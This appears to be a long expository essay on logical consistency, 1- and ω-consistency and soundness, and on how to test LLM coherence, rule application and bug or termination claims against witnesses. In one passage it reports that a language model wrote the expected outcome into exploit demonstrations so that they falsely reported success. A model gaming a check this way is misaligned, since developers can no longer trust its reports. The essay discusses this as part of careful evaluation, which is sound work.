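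Each model received 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. Over 100 cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model of August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, were also less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. A profit of 0.199 means that, in an average case, at least one of the 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points.

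GPT-OSS-120B also shows that answer stability and coherence are different properties. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so most of its incoherence is not random noise. A coherence score also depends on how the questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. When they asked the questions separately and added an irrelevant remark, it could increase tenfold. One of the worst remarks was that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", because a model might then lean towards 70% for both an event and its opposite.

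Forecasters that can search the web have the same problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster for the probabilities of events and their complements. Each pair should sum to 1, but the typical departure was about 0.22 (a mean squared error of 0.047). When exactly one of a list of outcomes had to occur, the typical departure was about 0.47. The researchers then trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and revise the probabilities together, which reduced both squared errors by about 90%.

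Part of the incoherence may come from the way language models learn. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a training text by two authors with recognisably different styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first author's style. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a bettor can buy a $1 bet on the claim for $0.40 in one style and sell it for $0.60 in the other, making a certain profit of $0.20. Style is reasonable evidence for predicting what an author will write next, but a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true, so an assistant should ignore it. More data of the same kind would not remove the conflict, because the training objective never compares answers to the same question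 in two contexts.

Testing for full coherence is hard even when the tester already has the system's answers. Dragonevskiy points out that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time bounded by a polynomial in the number of statements. Testers therefore check small groups of statements, which can miss a conflict. Suppose a system gives each of three candidates a 0.5 probability of winning, when only one can win. Checking the candidates in pairs finds no conflict, because any two of the probabilities sum to 1, but all three sum to 1.5. A bettor could sell the system a ticket on each candidate for $0.50, payable at $1 if that candidate wins, and would collect $1.50 while paying out at most $1.

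### Coherence in the limit

No real reasoner can be expected to be fully coherent about mathematical statements. A coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to everything its axioms imply, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. If its axioms implied Fermat's Last Theorem, it would have been certain of the theorem before anyone proved it in 1994.

*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a standard that a computer can meet. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues summarize it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), an algorithm assigns a probability to every statement of a formal language and revises them each day. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited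 profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

A bettor may therefore find some Dutch books against a logical inductor, but cannot exploit it forever. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that, as a result, the probability of every provable statement tends to 1, the probability of every refutable statement tends to 0, and if one statement provably implies another, its probability settles at a value no higher than the other's. The probabilities are thus coherent in the limit, though they may be incoherent on any given day. A test on one day cannot show that an algorithm falls short of this standard, because any finite set of profitable bets against the algorithm is compatible with the standard.

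### What a clean result supports

If the true violation rate is p, the probability that n independent tests find no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, since any higher rate would produce no violations less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so a thousand tests without a violation would give a bound of about 0.3%. Yuan and colleagues used this calculation to check their question generator. They reviewed 50 groups of each of three kinds by hand and found no faulty ones, which gives a bound of 5.82% for each kind and 1.98% for all 150 groups pooled.

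The bound applies only to tests drawn in the same way. In the chess study, Fluri and colleagues also took 400,000 positions from real games and swapped the two players' places. Leela's rating never changed by more than 0.75. If the positions are independent, the 95% bound is 7.5 per million. But Leela's rating changed by more than 0.75 on about 0.02% of the rotated and reflected pawnless boards, which is more than 20 times that bound. Independence also matters because a tester learns less from five rewordings of one question than from five unrelated questions.

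A system can also pass these tests for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording tests. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy found a similar case in practice, a 7-billion-parameter model that had almost no measured incoherence and was close to fully confident on most questions. Testing a wider range of rules can catch the forecaster that always answers 50%, but the one that is certain of an absurd outcome will pass every test of coherence. Only a comparison with the truth can show whether consistent answers are more often right.

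Consistency in the logician's sense allows no exceptions, and clean tests on a sample cannot establish it, because the upper bound on the violation rate after n clean tests, 3/n, is never zero. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, and a system that handled 10,000 such groups of questions a day would then contradict itself about 30 times a day. Many users could accept that, but a theory with a single contradiction has lost the guarantee that its Π1 theorems are true. To rule out exceptions by testing, a tester would have to fix a finite list of statements and check all of it. A computer can easily check the 499,500 pairs in a list of 1,000 statements, but a contradiction may require three or more statements, and the list has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

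## 1-consistency and ω-consistency

A consistent theory can prove that a program halts even though the program runs forever. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Two stronger properties, 1-consistency and ω-consistency, exclude theories like this one.

### PA plus "PA is inconsistent"

Con(PA) is the statement "no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1", and ¬Con(PA) is its negation, "some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1". The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) adds this negation to the axioms of PA. In *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it the "self-hating theory".

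If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA). If PA + ¬Con(PA) were inconsistent, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which is impossible for a consistent PA by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If PA is consistent, the extra axiom ¬Con(PA) is false, and PA proves of each particular number that it does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1. The axiom is a Σ1 statement, because a program can check whether a given number encodes such a proof. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that some number encodes one, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. These theorems do not produce a contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and ruling out finitely many numbers leaves open that a larger one encodes such a proof.

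If PA is consistent, a program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 runs forever, but PA + ¬Con(PA), which is then also consistent, proves that the program halts. A developer who trusted this theorem because the theory is consistent would wrongly expect the program to halt, although any buffer safety property that the theory proves would still hold.

Because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, it has a model, and the model must contain an element X that encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1, as the false axiom requires. Aaronson points out that the theory proves X to be greater than 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, since PA can prove that no smaller number encodes such a proof. The same argument works for any other standard number, so X must be larger than all of them. As the mathematics blogger Yan Sheng explains, the "proof" that X encodes has nonstandard length, so it is not a real proof.

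### 1-consistency

Boolos (1985), in *1-Consistency and the Diamond*, credits the logician Georg Kreisel with the definition of 1-consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if there is no checkable property P for which it proves both "some number has P" and, for each number n, "n lacks P". Checkable here means primitive recursive, meaning that a program can test for P using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

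1-consistency is defined only in terms of proofs, but for a theory T that contains Q it is equivalent to Σ1-soundness, the condition that all Σ1 theorems of T are true.

Suppose T proves the false statement "some number has P". Then every number lacks P, and a finite computation verifies each case, so T proves that each number lacks P and is 1-inconsistent. Conversely, suppose T is 1-inconsistent, meaning it proves "some number has P" and refutes every instance. If no number has P, T has proved a false Σ1 statement. If some number n has P, T proves that n has P and also refutes it, so T is inconsistent and proves every statement, including the false Σ1 ones.

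*Doubly partially conservative sentences* (2025) gives a version for two theories, U and a consistent theory T that contains it. U has a false Σ1 theorem exactly when T refutes every instance of some Σ1 statement that U proves. U already refutes every false instance, so a developer gains nothing here by using a stronger theory for the refutations.

For programs, 1-consistency means that if the theory proves that a program halts, the program does halt. The developer may not learn from the theorem when it will halt. A program that counts from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ and stops has a short proof of halting, but at a billion steps per second it would run for about 3 × 10⁸³ years.

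Boolos also proves that a theory T is 1-consistent exactly when it is consistent with every true Π1 statement. T contradicts a true Π1 statement exactly when it proves that statement's negation, and the negations of true Π1 statements are the false Σ1 statements. PA + ¬Con(PA) is not 1-consistent because it contradicts Con(PA), a true Π1 statement.

Salehi and Seraji (2015) point out in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* that simple consistency fits the same pattern. A theory containing Q is simply consistent exactly when it is consistent with all true statements whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, which a finite calculation can settle. A consistent theory of this kind therefore never conflicts with the result of a finite calculation, and a 1-consistent one also never conflicts with a true claim that something never happens.

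### Programs that answer every request

If T is 1-consistent and contains Q, its Π2 theorems are true as well. These include theorems of the form "this program answers every request", which can be false if T is only consistent.

Suppose T proves "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is checkable. For any particular number n, T then proves "there is a y such that R(n, y)". This is a Σ1 statement, so it is true. Since n was arbitrary, the general statement is true.

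If the program assistant finds a PA proof that a server answers every request, and PA is 1-consistent, then the server does. Its response time may still grow without limit from one request to the next.

The assistant's own assertions carry no such guarantee, because this proof, like the one for Π1 theorems, needs closure under logical consequence.

1-consistency also doesn't ensure that a theory proves every true claim of this kind. Boolos mentions an example that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found by modifying Ramsey's theorem, a result about colourings. Given numbers n, k and m, a program searches for an N such that, however someone colours the n-element subsets of {1, …, N} with k colours, there is a set of at least m of these numbers whose n-element subsets all have the same colour, and the number of its members is at least its smallest member. The program always finds such an N. But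 PA proves that this claim is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, so if PA proved the claim, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

### Gödel's assumption and Rosser's improvement

ω-consistency is the older of the two notions. Kurt Gödel, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions* (1931), introduced it for his first incompleteness theorem. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no property φ for which it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for every number, and also proves "not every number has φ". Unlike in the definition of 1-consistency, φ need not be checkable.

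Gödel first sketched his proof under the assumption that everything the theory proves is true. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, recounts how Gödel then replaced this with an assumption he called "purely formal and much weaker", which concerns only what the theory proves.

The proof constructs a sentence G that is equivalent to "no number encodes a proof of G in T". Suppose T proves G. Then some number n encodes the proof, and T can verify this by a finite computation, so T also proves "some number encodes a proof of G". This last sentence is equivalent to ¬G, so T is inconsistent. Simple consistency is therefore enough to show that T does not prove G.

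Gödel needed an assumption stronger than consistency to show that T does not prove ¬G. Since T has no proof of G, no number encodes one, and T proves this for each number separately. If T also proved ¬G, it would prove that some number encodes a proof of G, which would make T ω-inconsistent.

Whether a number codes a proof is checkable, so 1-consistency is enough for this step, as Kreisel observed. According to Salehi, Gödel noted on the last page of his paper that a still weaker assumption suffices, namely that T is consistent with Con(T). Simple consistency is not enough for G, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and refutes its own Gödel sentence.

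Rosser showed in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church* (1936) that simple consistency suffices if one uses a different sentence. In its modern form, Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "for every number that encodes a proof of R, some smaller number encodes a proof of ¬R".

Suppose a consistent T proves R, and m encodes the proof. Since T is consistent, no number below m encodes a proof of ¬R, and T can prove this case by case. T then proves that R has a proof without a smaller proof of ¬R, which is equivalent to ¬R, so T is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. Now suppose that T proves ¬R, and m encodes that proof. No number up to m encodes a proof of R, and T can prove this case by case too. T therefore proves that any proof of R would have a code larger than m, so the proof encoded by m would be the smaller proof of ¬R that R requires. T then proves R as well, which again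 makes it inconsistent.

Gödel's argument involves an existence claim and refutations of its infinitely many instances, whereas Rosser's only requires checking the numbers up to m. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore states the first incompleteness theorem with consistency as the only assumption of this kind.

Some logicians see little remaining use for ω-consistency. Salehi quotes Craig Smoryński calling the notion "pointless" and largely agrees. Kolmakov notes in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) that modern presentations of Gödel's theorem often assume Σ1-soundness instead. The incompleteness theorem does not need ω-consistency, but ω-consistency guarantees some claims about programs that 1-consistency does not.

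### Claims that a deadline exists

Every ω-consistent theory T that contains Q is also 1-consistent. If T proved a false statement "some number has P", where P is checkable, it would also prove for each number that it lacks P, since no number has P. T would then be ω-inconsistent.

A similar argument applies to Σ2 statements, which begin with "there is" followed by "for all". An example is "there is a deadline k such that the server answers every request within k steps". This is stronger than "the server answers every request", because it excludes response times that grow without limit.

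Suppose an ω-consistent T containing Q proves that such a deadline exists, but there is none. Then for each k, some request goes unanswered for more than k steps. Running the server on that request for k steps verifies this, so it is a true Σ1 statement and T proves it. T therefore proves that 0 is not a suitable deadline, that 1 is not, and so on, while also proving that a suitable deadline exists, which contradicts its ω-consistency. The same argument works for any Σ2 statement, so T is Σ2-sound, meaning that all its Σ2 theorems are true.

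Salehi proves that the guarantee also covers claims one step more complex, such as "for each customer there is a deadline that the server meets on all that customer's requests". Salehi also proves that an ω-consistent theory can still have false theorems that are more complex than these.

### A theory that is 1-consistent but not ω-consistent

Restricting induction gives an example of a theory that is 1-consistent but ω-inconsistent. IΣ1 is the part of PA that allows induction only for Σ1 properties, and IΣ2 also allows it for Σ2 properties. Adding a single induction axiom A, for a suitable property φ, turns IΣ1 into IΣ2. This axiom is the statement that if 0 has φ, and x + 1 has φ whenever x does, then every number has φ.

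Let T be IΣ1 plus the negation of A. The negation implies that 0 has φ, that x + 1 has φ whenever x does, and that some number lacks φ. From the first two, T can derive φ(1), then φ(2), and so on, so it proves φ(n) for each particular number n. Since T also proves that some number lacks φ, it is ω-inconsistent. As Salehi explains, the same is true of any theory with a negated induction axiom.

To show that T is 1-consistent, it is enough to show that T is consistent with every true Π1 statement. Suppose T contradicts one of them, π. Then IΣ1 + π proves A, and hence everything IΣ2 proves. Kolmakov cites a theorem of Daniel Leivant and Hiroakira Ono that induction for Σ2 properties is equivalent to the principle that any statement up to a fixed complexity is true if a certain weak arithmetic proves it. So IΣ2 proves "if π is true, then IΣ1 + π is consistent". IΣ1 + π would therefore prove its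 own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But π and the axioms of IΣ1 are all true of the standard numbers, so IΣ1 + π is consistent. Therefore T contradicts no true Π1 statement.

A developer could rely on this theory when it proves that a program halts or answers every request, even though one of its axioms is false. Salehi shows that for any level of complexity, there is an ω-inconsistent theory whose theorems up to that level are all true.

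### A constant that differs from every number

If every theorem of a theory is true of the standard numbers, the theory is ω-consistent, because its theorems could not all be true if it proved of each individual number that it has φ and also proved that some number lacks φ. This argument assumes that the theory uses only the language of arithmetic, in which every statement is either true or false of the standard numbers.

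Suppose someone adds to PA a new name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. The resulting theory is arithmetically sound, meaning that every theorem that does not mention c is true. Any proof of such a theorem uses only finitely many of the new axioms, so c can stand for an ordinary number that satisfies them. The theorem is true under that choice of c, and because it does not mention c, its truth does not depend on the choice.

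The theory is also ω-inconsistent. It proves "some number equals c", since c equals itself, but it also proves that 0 does not equal c, that 1 does not, and so on. Because "x = c" is an atomic formula, the simplest kind, the theory also fails the proof-based definition of 1-consistency if P may mention c. Yet all its Σ1 theorems in the language of arithmetic are true, including those stating that programs halt.

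Simple consistency, 1-consistency, ω-consistency and soundness form a single order of increasing strength only for theories in the language of arithmetic. A theory with other terms can be ω-inconsistent even though all its statements about numbers are true. A learned system has a much larger vocabulary than arithmetic, so an ω-inconsistency in it might involve only an undefined term and leave its claims about programs unaffected.

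### Refuting "never" and refuting "halts"

The kinds of claim that these grades guarantee also differ in what a finite run or test can establish.

| Claim | Form | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? | Grade that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program never writes outside its buffer | Π1 | No | Yes | Simple consistency |
| The program halts on input 7 | Σ1 | Yes | No | 1-consistency |
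| The server answers every request | Π2 | No | No | 1-consistency |
| Some fixed deadline holds for every request | Σ2 | No | No | ω-consistency |

A single run in which a program misbehaves refutes the claim that it never does. But no run, however long, can refute a false claim that a program halts, because a program that has run for a million years might still halt at the next step.

Refuting a false claim that a program halts requires a proof that it runs forever. This is easy if the program returns to exactly the same state, including all its memory, without having received new input, because it will then repeat the same steps forever. A program whose whole state fits into 64 bytes has at most 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible states, so it must halt or repeat a state within that many steps, though that is too many to run in practice. No general method works for programs with unlimited memory,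 because Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program halts. The proof can also be very hard to find, as it was for a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Violations also become harder to detect as the grades get stronger. A tester can show that a theory is inconsistent by writing down a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation. To show that it is 1-inconsistent, she needs a proof in the theory that some program halts, and she must also know that the program runs forever, which she cannot learn by running it. To show that it is ω-inconsistent, she has to show that infinitely many statements all have proofs.

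Boolos makes this precise for theories that consist of PA and one further axiom. The claim that such a theory is consistent is Π1, the claim that it is 1-consistent is Π2, and the claim that it is ω-consistent is Π3. He also shows that no general reformulation lowers the level of any of these claims. For example, PA plus the axiom "this server answers every request" is 1-consistent exactly when the server answers every request. If some request never gets an answer, that fact is a true Π1 statement that contradicts the axiom. If every request gets an answer, all the theory's axioms are true. A developer who tried to justify the axiom by first establishing the theory's 1-consistency would therefore have to establish the claim about the server anyway.

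## Testing general claims against instances and existence claims against witnesses

A learned system can fail in ways that resemble 1-inconsistency and ω-inconsistency. It may say that something exists when it doesn't, or its general claims may conflict with its answers about particular cases. The formal definitions involve infinitely many cases, but a tester can ask about only finitely many, so she tests for finite analogues of these properties.

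### Finite domains

Suppose a program reads a single byte, so it has 256 possible inputs. The program assistant says that some input crashes the program, but in 256 separate sessions, one for each input, the assistant says the input is safe. These 257 answers are inconsistent in the ordinary sense, but a tester needs all of them to show it, because any 256 of them could be true together.

ω-inconsistency without a plain contradiction can arise only when the domain is unbounded, as in "some input, of whatever length, crashes this program". No finite number of "safe" verdicts conflicts with that claim, because a longer input could be the exception. Nobody can collect infinitely many verdicts, and a language model that accepts texts only up to a fixed length can receive only finitely many questions. Its raw answers about individual inputs therefore never make it ω-inconsistent. If it affirms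 that an exception exists and denies a thousand instances, the tester has not found an error. She has a reason to ask for the exception.

A model can misjudge a general claim even when the prompt contains every instance. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt told the model to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

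### Stating a rule and using it

A definition is also a general claim, since it implies a verdict on every case. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that define a concept correctly can use it. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept and then did three further tasks:

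- classification: decide whether a given example fits the concept
- generation: produce an example that also meets some extra condition
- editing: change an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The team doubled the classification rate so that random guessing would score 1, so the models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. In a separate test, models produced examples and non-examples and later judged them. Their judgements conflicted with the original instruction in 11% of cases on average, from about 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

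Mancoridis and colleagues named this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were said to be only façades. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. If a model can define a concept and then misapply it in ways no person would, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that the model understands the concept.

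A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline and that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. This is a good objection to the claim that the failures are unlike human ones, but it doesn't change the fact that the models made errors. The post also argues that doubling inflates the numbers. That is fair for classification, but the post's corrected table also halves the generation and editing rates, which had never been doubled.

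Some of the counted errors may also be disagreements about labels. For the psychological concepts, three experts voted on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a given bias, and the majority vote counted as the right answer. The models disagreed with these votes in 31–41% of cases. In game theory, where the answer follows from the definition, they misclassified 9–27% of cases.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) took a similar approach in *PotARCin*, with newer models and rules that a computer can check. They used 400 puzzles from the public collection ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. A model stated the rule as a Python program. In separate sessions, it classified new pairs, generated a pair of its own, repaired a faulty pair, and worked backwards from an output to an input.

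Errors after a correct program were less frequent than in the earlier study, though the material is too different for a direct comparison. GPT-5.4 misclassified 90 of 3,185 pairs (3%), and 113 of the 639 pairs it generated (18%) were wrong. Across all five models, the error rates were 3–17% for classification and 7–22% for generation. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and some had probably seen these puzzles in training.

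The error rates above are more informative about how often a model departs from its own rule than another figure that Beger and colleagues emphasise. They found that when the program was correct and the answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time, and they take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong classification, so the 21% agreement must come largely from programs that passed the puzzle's own examples and failed elsewhere.

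One success per task is also weak evidence that a model has mastered a rule. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task and tested it ten more times on each, mostly with new examples. The model failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

Supplying a missing rule removes only some errors of this kind. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test on contract questions in which about half of GPT-5.6-terra's initial errors remained after the prompt included the contract's own definition of the term. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, separates missing knowledge from failure to apply it. With the necessary knowledge in the prompt, all but one of the models answered 83–100% of moderately demanding questions correctly, but accuracy on the most demanding ones was only 63–94%.

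### A software fault, with and without an input

An existence claim allows a more decisive test, because the tester can ask for a witness and check it. If the witness passes, the claim is true, even if the system that produced it is unreliable.

Suppose the program assistant reports that a function overflows a 64-byte buffer when it copies a user name into it. Without an input that triggers the overflow, the developer has to study the code, and may find after an hour that an earlier check rejects any name longer than 63 bytes. If the assistant supplies an 80-byte name, she can run the program on it with a tool that detects writes outside the buffer. If the tool detects an overflow, she has confirmed the report within seconds. If it detects none, this name is not a witness, but another input might be.

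Reports without witnesses burden the people who receive them. According to *Ulysses* (2026), the maintainers of the file-transfer software curl found that about 20% of the submissions to their bug bounty programme were incorrect reports generated by AI. These reports were fluent and plausible but included nothing anyone could run.

*OpenAnt* (2026) shows how much running code adds to a model's own review. The tool uses language models to flag possible security faults and then check whether an attacker could exploit them. This review kept 190 of 376 candidates. The tool then tested all 190 by running code. It confirmed 144, failed to reproduce 13, and got no clear result for the other 33. Faults that depend on timing are hard to reproduce automatically, so some of the unconfirmed ones may be real.

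The check has to run the real program. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes demonstrations that reported success without reaching the vulnerable code, because a language model had written the expected outcome into them. A tester can guard against this by also running the input on a repaired version of the program, which should not fail. But this is too strict as an absolute requirement, since a repaired program may still crash from a related fault. In one comparison in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a rule requiring a clean exit from the repaired version rejected 56 of 106 genuine demonstrations. Careful checking can still be very accurate. Inspection upheld 447 of the 449 demonstrations that the benchmark had marked as verified.

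The verdict that code has no fault is a general claim, so no single run can confirm it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports that every language model tested dismissed some confirmed bugs when deciding which warnings about Android drivers to dismiss. The warnings came from a static analyser, a program that looks for faults without running the code. The paper proposes that the model instead write the missing context as code and leave the decision to the analyser. People can then inspect the assumptions, which they cannot do with a bare explanation of why there is no bug.

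### A mathematical object

Mathematical existence claims can be just as easy to check. Suppose a model asserts that there is a two-player game in which, at equilibrium, Player 1 chooses "up" with probability 0.3. Equilibrium means that neither player can gain on average by changing only their own strategy. The model offers this game as a witness, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
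|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 0, 7 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: down | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

If Player 1 chooses "up" with probability 0.3, Player 2 expects 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 from "left" and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from "right", so Player 2 cannot gain by switching. If Player 2 chooses each action half the time, Player 1 expects 0.5 from either action. The game therefore has the required equilibrium, so the claim is true.

If the model had swapped the 7 and the 3, Player 2 would expect 0.9 from "left" and 4.9 from "right", and would always choose "right". The check would fail, but the existence claim would still be true, as the first game shows.

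Mancoridis and colleagues set generation tasks of this kind and checked the payoffs with a program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 22% of them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all. Each model had at most nine tasks, so these rates are rough, but every model in the study had at least one failure that a simple calculation could detect.

### Predicting whether programs terminate

Finding a witness is harder when the claim is that a program can run forever. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition and asked them to decide whether each program halts on every input. About a third of the programs run forever on some input.

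The best models were usually right. The published results imply that about 3% of GPT-5's "can run forever" verdicts were wrong, and that it missed about 2% of the programs that can run forever. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were about 5% and 2%. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.49 for programs that can run forever, against 0.97 for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of these verdicts that are correct with the share of such programs found. Scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 also failed on about 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by wrongly predicting that they could run forever.

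A model that predicted a program would run forever also had to describe such a run, called a witness, as a graph of program states containing a cycle. When GPT-5's verdict was correct, a separate validator program accepted only 41% of its witnesses. Sultan and colleagues used only one validator, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators does, so the competition might have accepted more. A developer who acted only on witnesses accepted by this one validator would have ignored more than half of GPT-5's correct warnings.

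The format of the witness accounts for some of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a simple condition describing the inputs that make a program run forever. For a loop that adds 2 to x as long as x is even, the condition is "x is even". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition in 87% of attempts on 40 short programs with linear conditions, and in 77% on 40 with products or squares. The team counted a condition as wrong if it covered only some of these inputs. That is too strict for an existence claim, because "x = 4" is enough to show that the example loop can run forever.

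### When there is no witness

No single witness can prove that a program halts on every input, but the developer can ask for a termination argument. This is usually a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step of a loop and cannot fall forever, such as a whole number that never drops below zero while the loop runs.

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop that runs while x is greater than 0. Each step replaces x by x − y and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 3 and y at −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0, so it does not fall at every step. No other linear expression in x and y can prove on its own that the loop halts for all starting values. But −y falls at every step, and once it is negative, y is positive, so x falls at every step too. The pair (−y, x) therefore proves that the loop halts.

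In their tool, RAINFALL, a language model proposes such quantities and a conventional verification program checks them. For this loop, the checker rejected one proposal, (−y, x − 2), with a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1, where both quantities are already −1 but the loop has another step to run. With this counterexample in the prompt, the model corrected the second quantity to x. Another proposal changed the program by replacing x − y with x − 1, so the tool also checks that the original code is intact.

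With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating programs and returned "Unknown" for the rest. In at least three of those remaining cases, the model had given a correct argument, but the checker needed more than its 60-second limit to confirm it. The proofs ignore integer overflow, which has to be ruled out separately.

If neither a witness nor an argument passes a check, the developer should mark the claim as unconfirmed. The competition's scoring indicates roughly how confident a system should be before it answers anyway. A correct "halts" scores 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores 0. If p is the probability that the program halts, the expected score for answering "halts" is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 94%. A correct "can run forever" scores nothing without a valid witness, and a wrong one loses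 16 points, so a system without a witness does better to answer "unknown".

Sultan and colleagues also tried repeated sampling to decide when to abstain. They drew ten answers per program and returned "unknown" unless all the answers that gave a verdict agreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895, out of a possible 4,079, because it avoided many heavily penalized errors. Unanimous answers can still share a mistake, so the claims that pass this filter are also unconfirmed. A developer who has to run such a program anyway can stop it after a fixed number of steps, so that her system doesn't depend on whether the program halts by itself.

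## Soundness and the full hierarchy

An ω-consistent theory can still prove false statements about programs. Only soundness rules out every such error. A sequence of properties lies between 1-consistency and soundness, one for each level of complexity that an arithmetical statement can have.

### Σn-soundness

A Σn statement consists of n alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all", starting with "there is", followed by a checkable condition. A Πn statement is the same but starts with "for all". For example, "some configuration lets this server answer every request" is Σ3 because it means that there is a configuration such that, for every request, there is a number k such that the server answers within k steps.

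A theory is Σn-sound if every Σn statement it proves is true. For theories containing Q, Σ1-soundness is the same as 1-consistency. A theory is arithmetically sound if it is Σn-sound for every n, so that everything it proves in the language of arithmetic is true.

Every Π2 theorem of a 1-consistent theory is true. The same argument works at every level, so every Π(n+1) theorem of a Σn-sound theory is also true.

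Salehi and Seraji also extend the other description of 1-consistency, showing that a theory containing Q is Σn-sound exactly when it is consistent with all true Πn statements. A sound theory is therefore consistent with every truth of arithmetic.

### Other uses of the word "sound"

Logicians also call a rule of inference sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If a theory has true axioms and sound rules, all its theorems are true. PA + ¬Con(PA) uses the same sound rules as PA, but it proves falsehoods because its axiom ¬Con(PA) is false (assuming, as before, that PA is consistent).

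A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Soundness depends on the theory as well as the program. A checker that perfectly follows the rules of PA + ¬Con(PA) will accept a proof of the false claim that PA is inconsistent. When programmers talk about soundness, they often mean only the program. For example, Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* uses "soundness bug" for a fault in the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs.

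Soundness is harder to define than consistency. In *Soundness of Lean/CIC* (Ozdemir and Carneiro, 2023), an exchange on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, Carneiro explains that consistency concerns only what a theory proves. Defining soundness also requires saying which of two contradictory statements is wrong, and that requires a model or some other account of what the statements mean. For arithmetic, the standard natural numbers serve as the model.

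### An ω-consistent theory with a false theorem

Let ω-Con(PA) be the statement that PA is ω-consistent, and let PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) be PA with the negation of that statement added as an axiom. The axioms of PA are true of the standard numbers, so PA is sound and therefore ω-consistent. This makes the added axiom false, but the enlarged theory is still ω-consistent.

The false axiom is the Σ3 statement that there is a property φ such that PA proves "some number lacks φ" and, for every number n, PA proves that n has φ.

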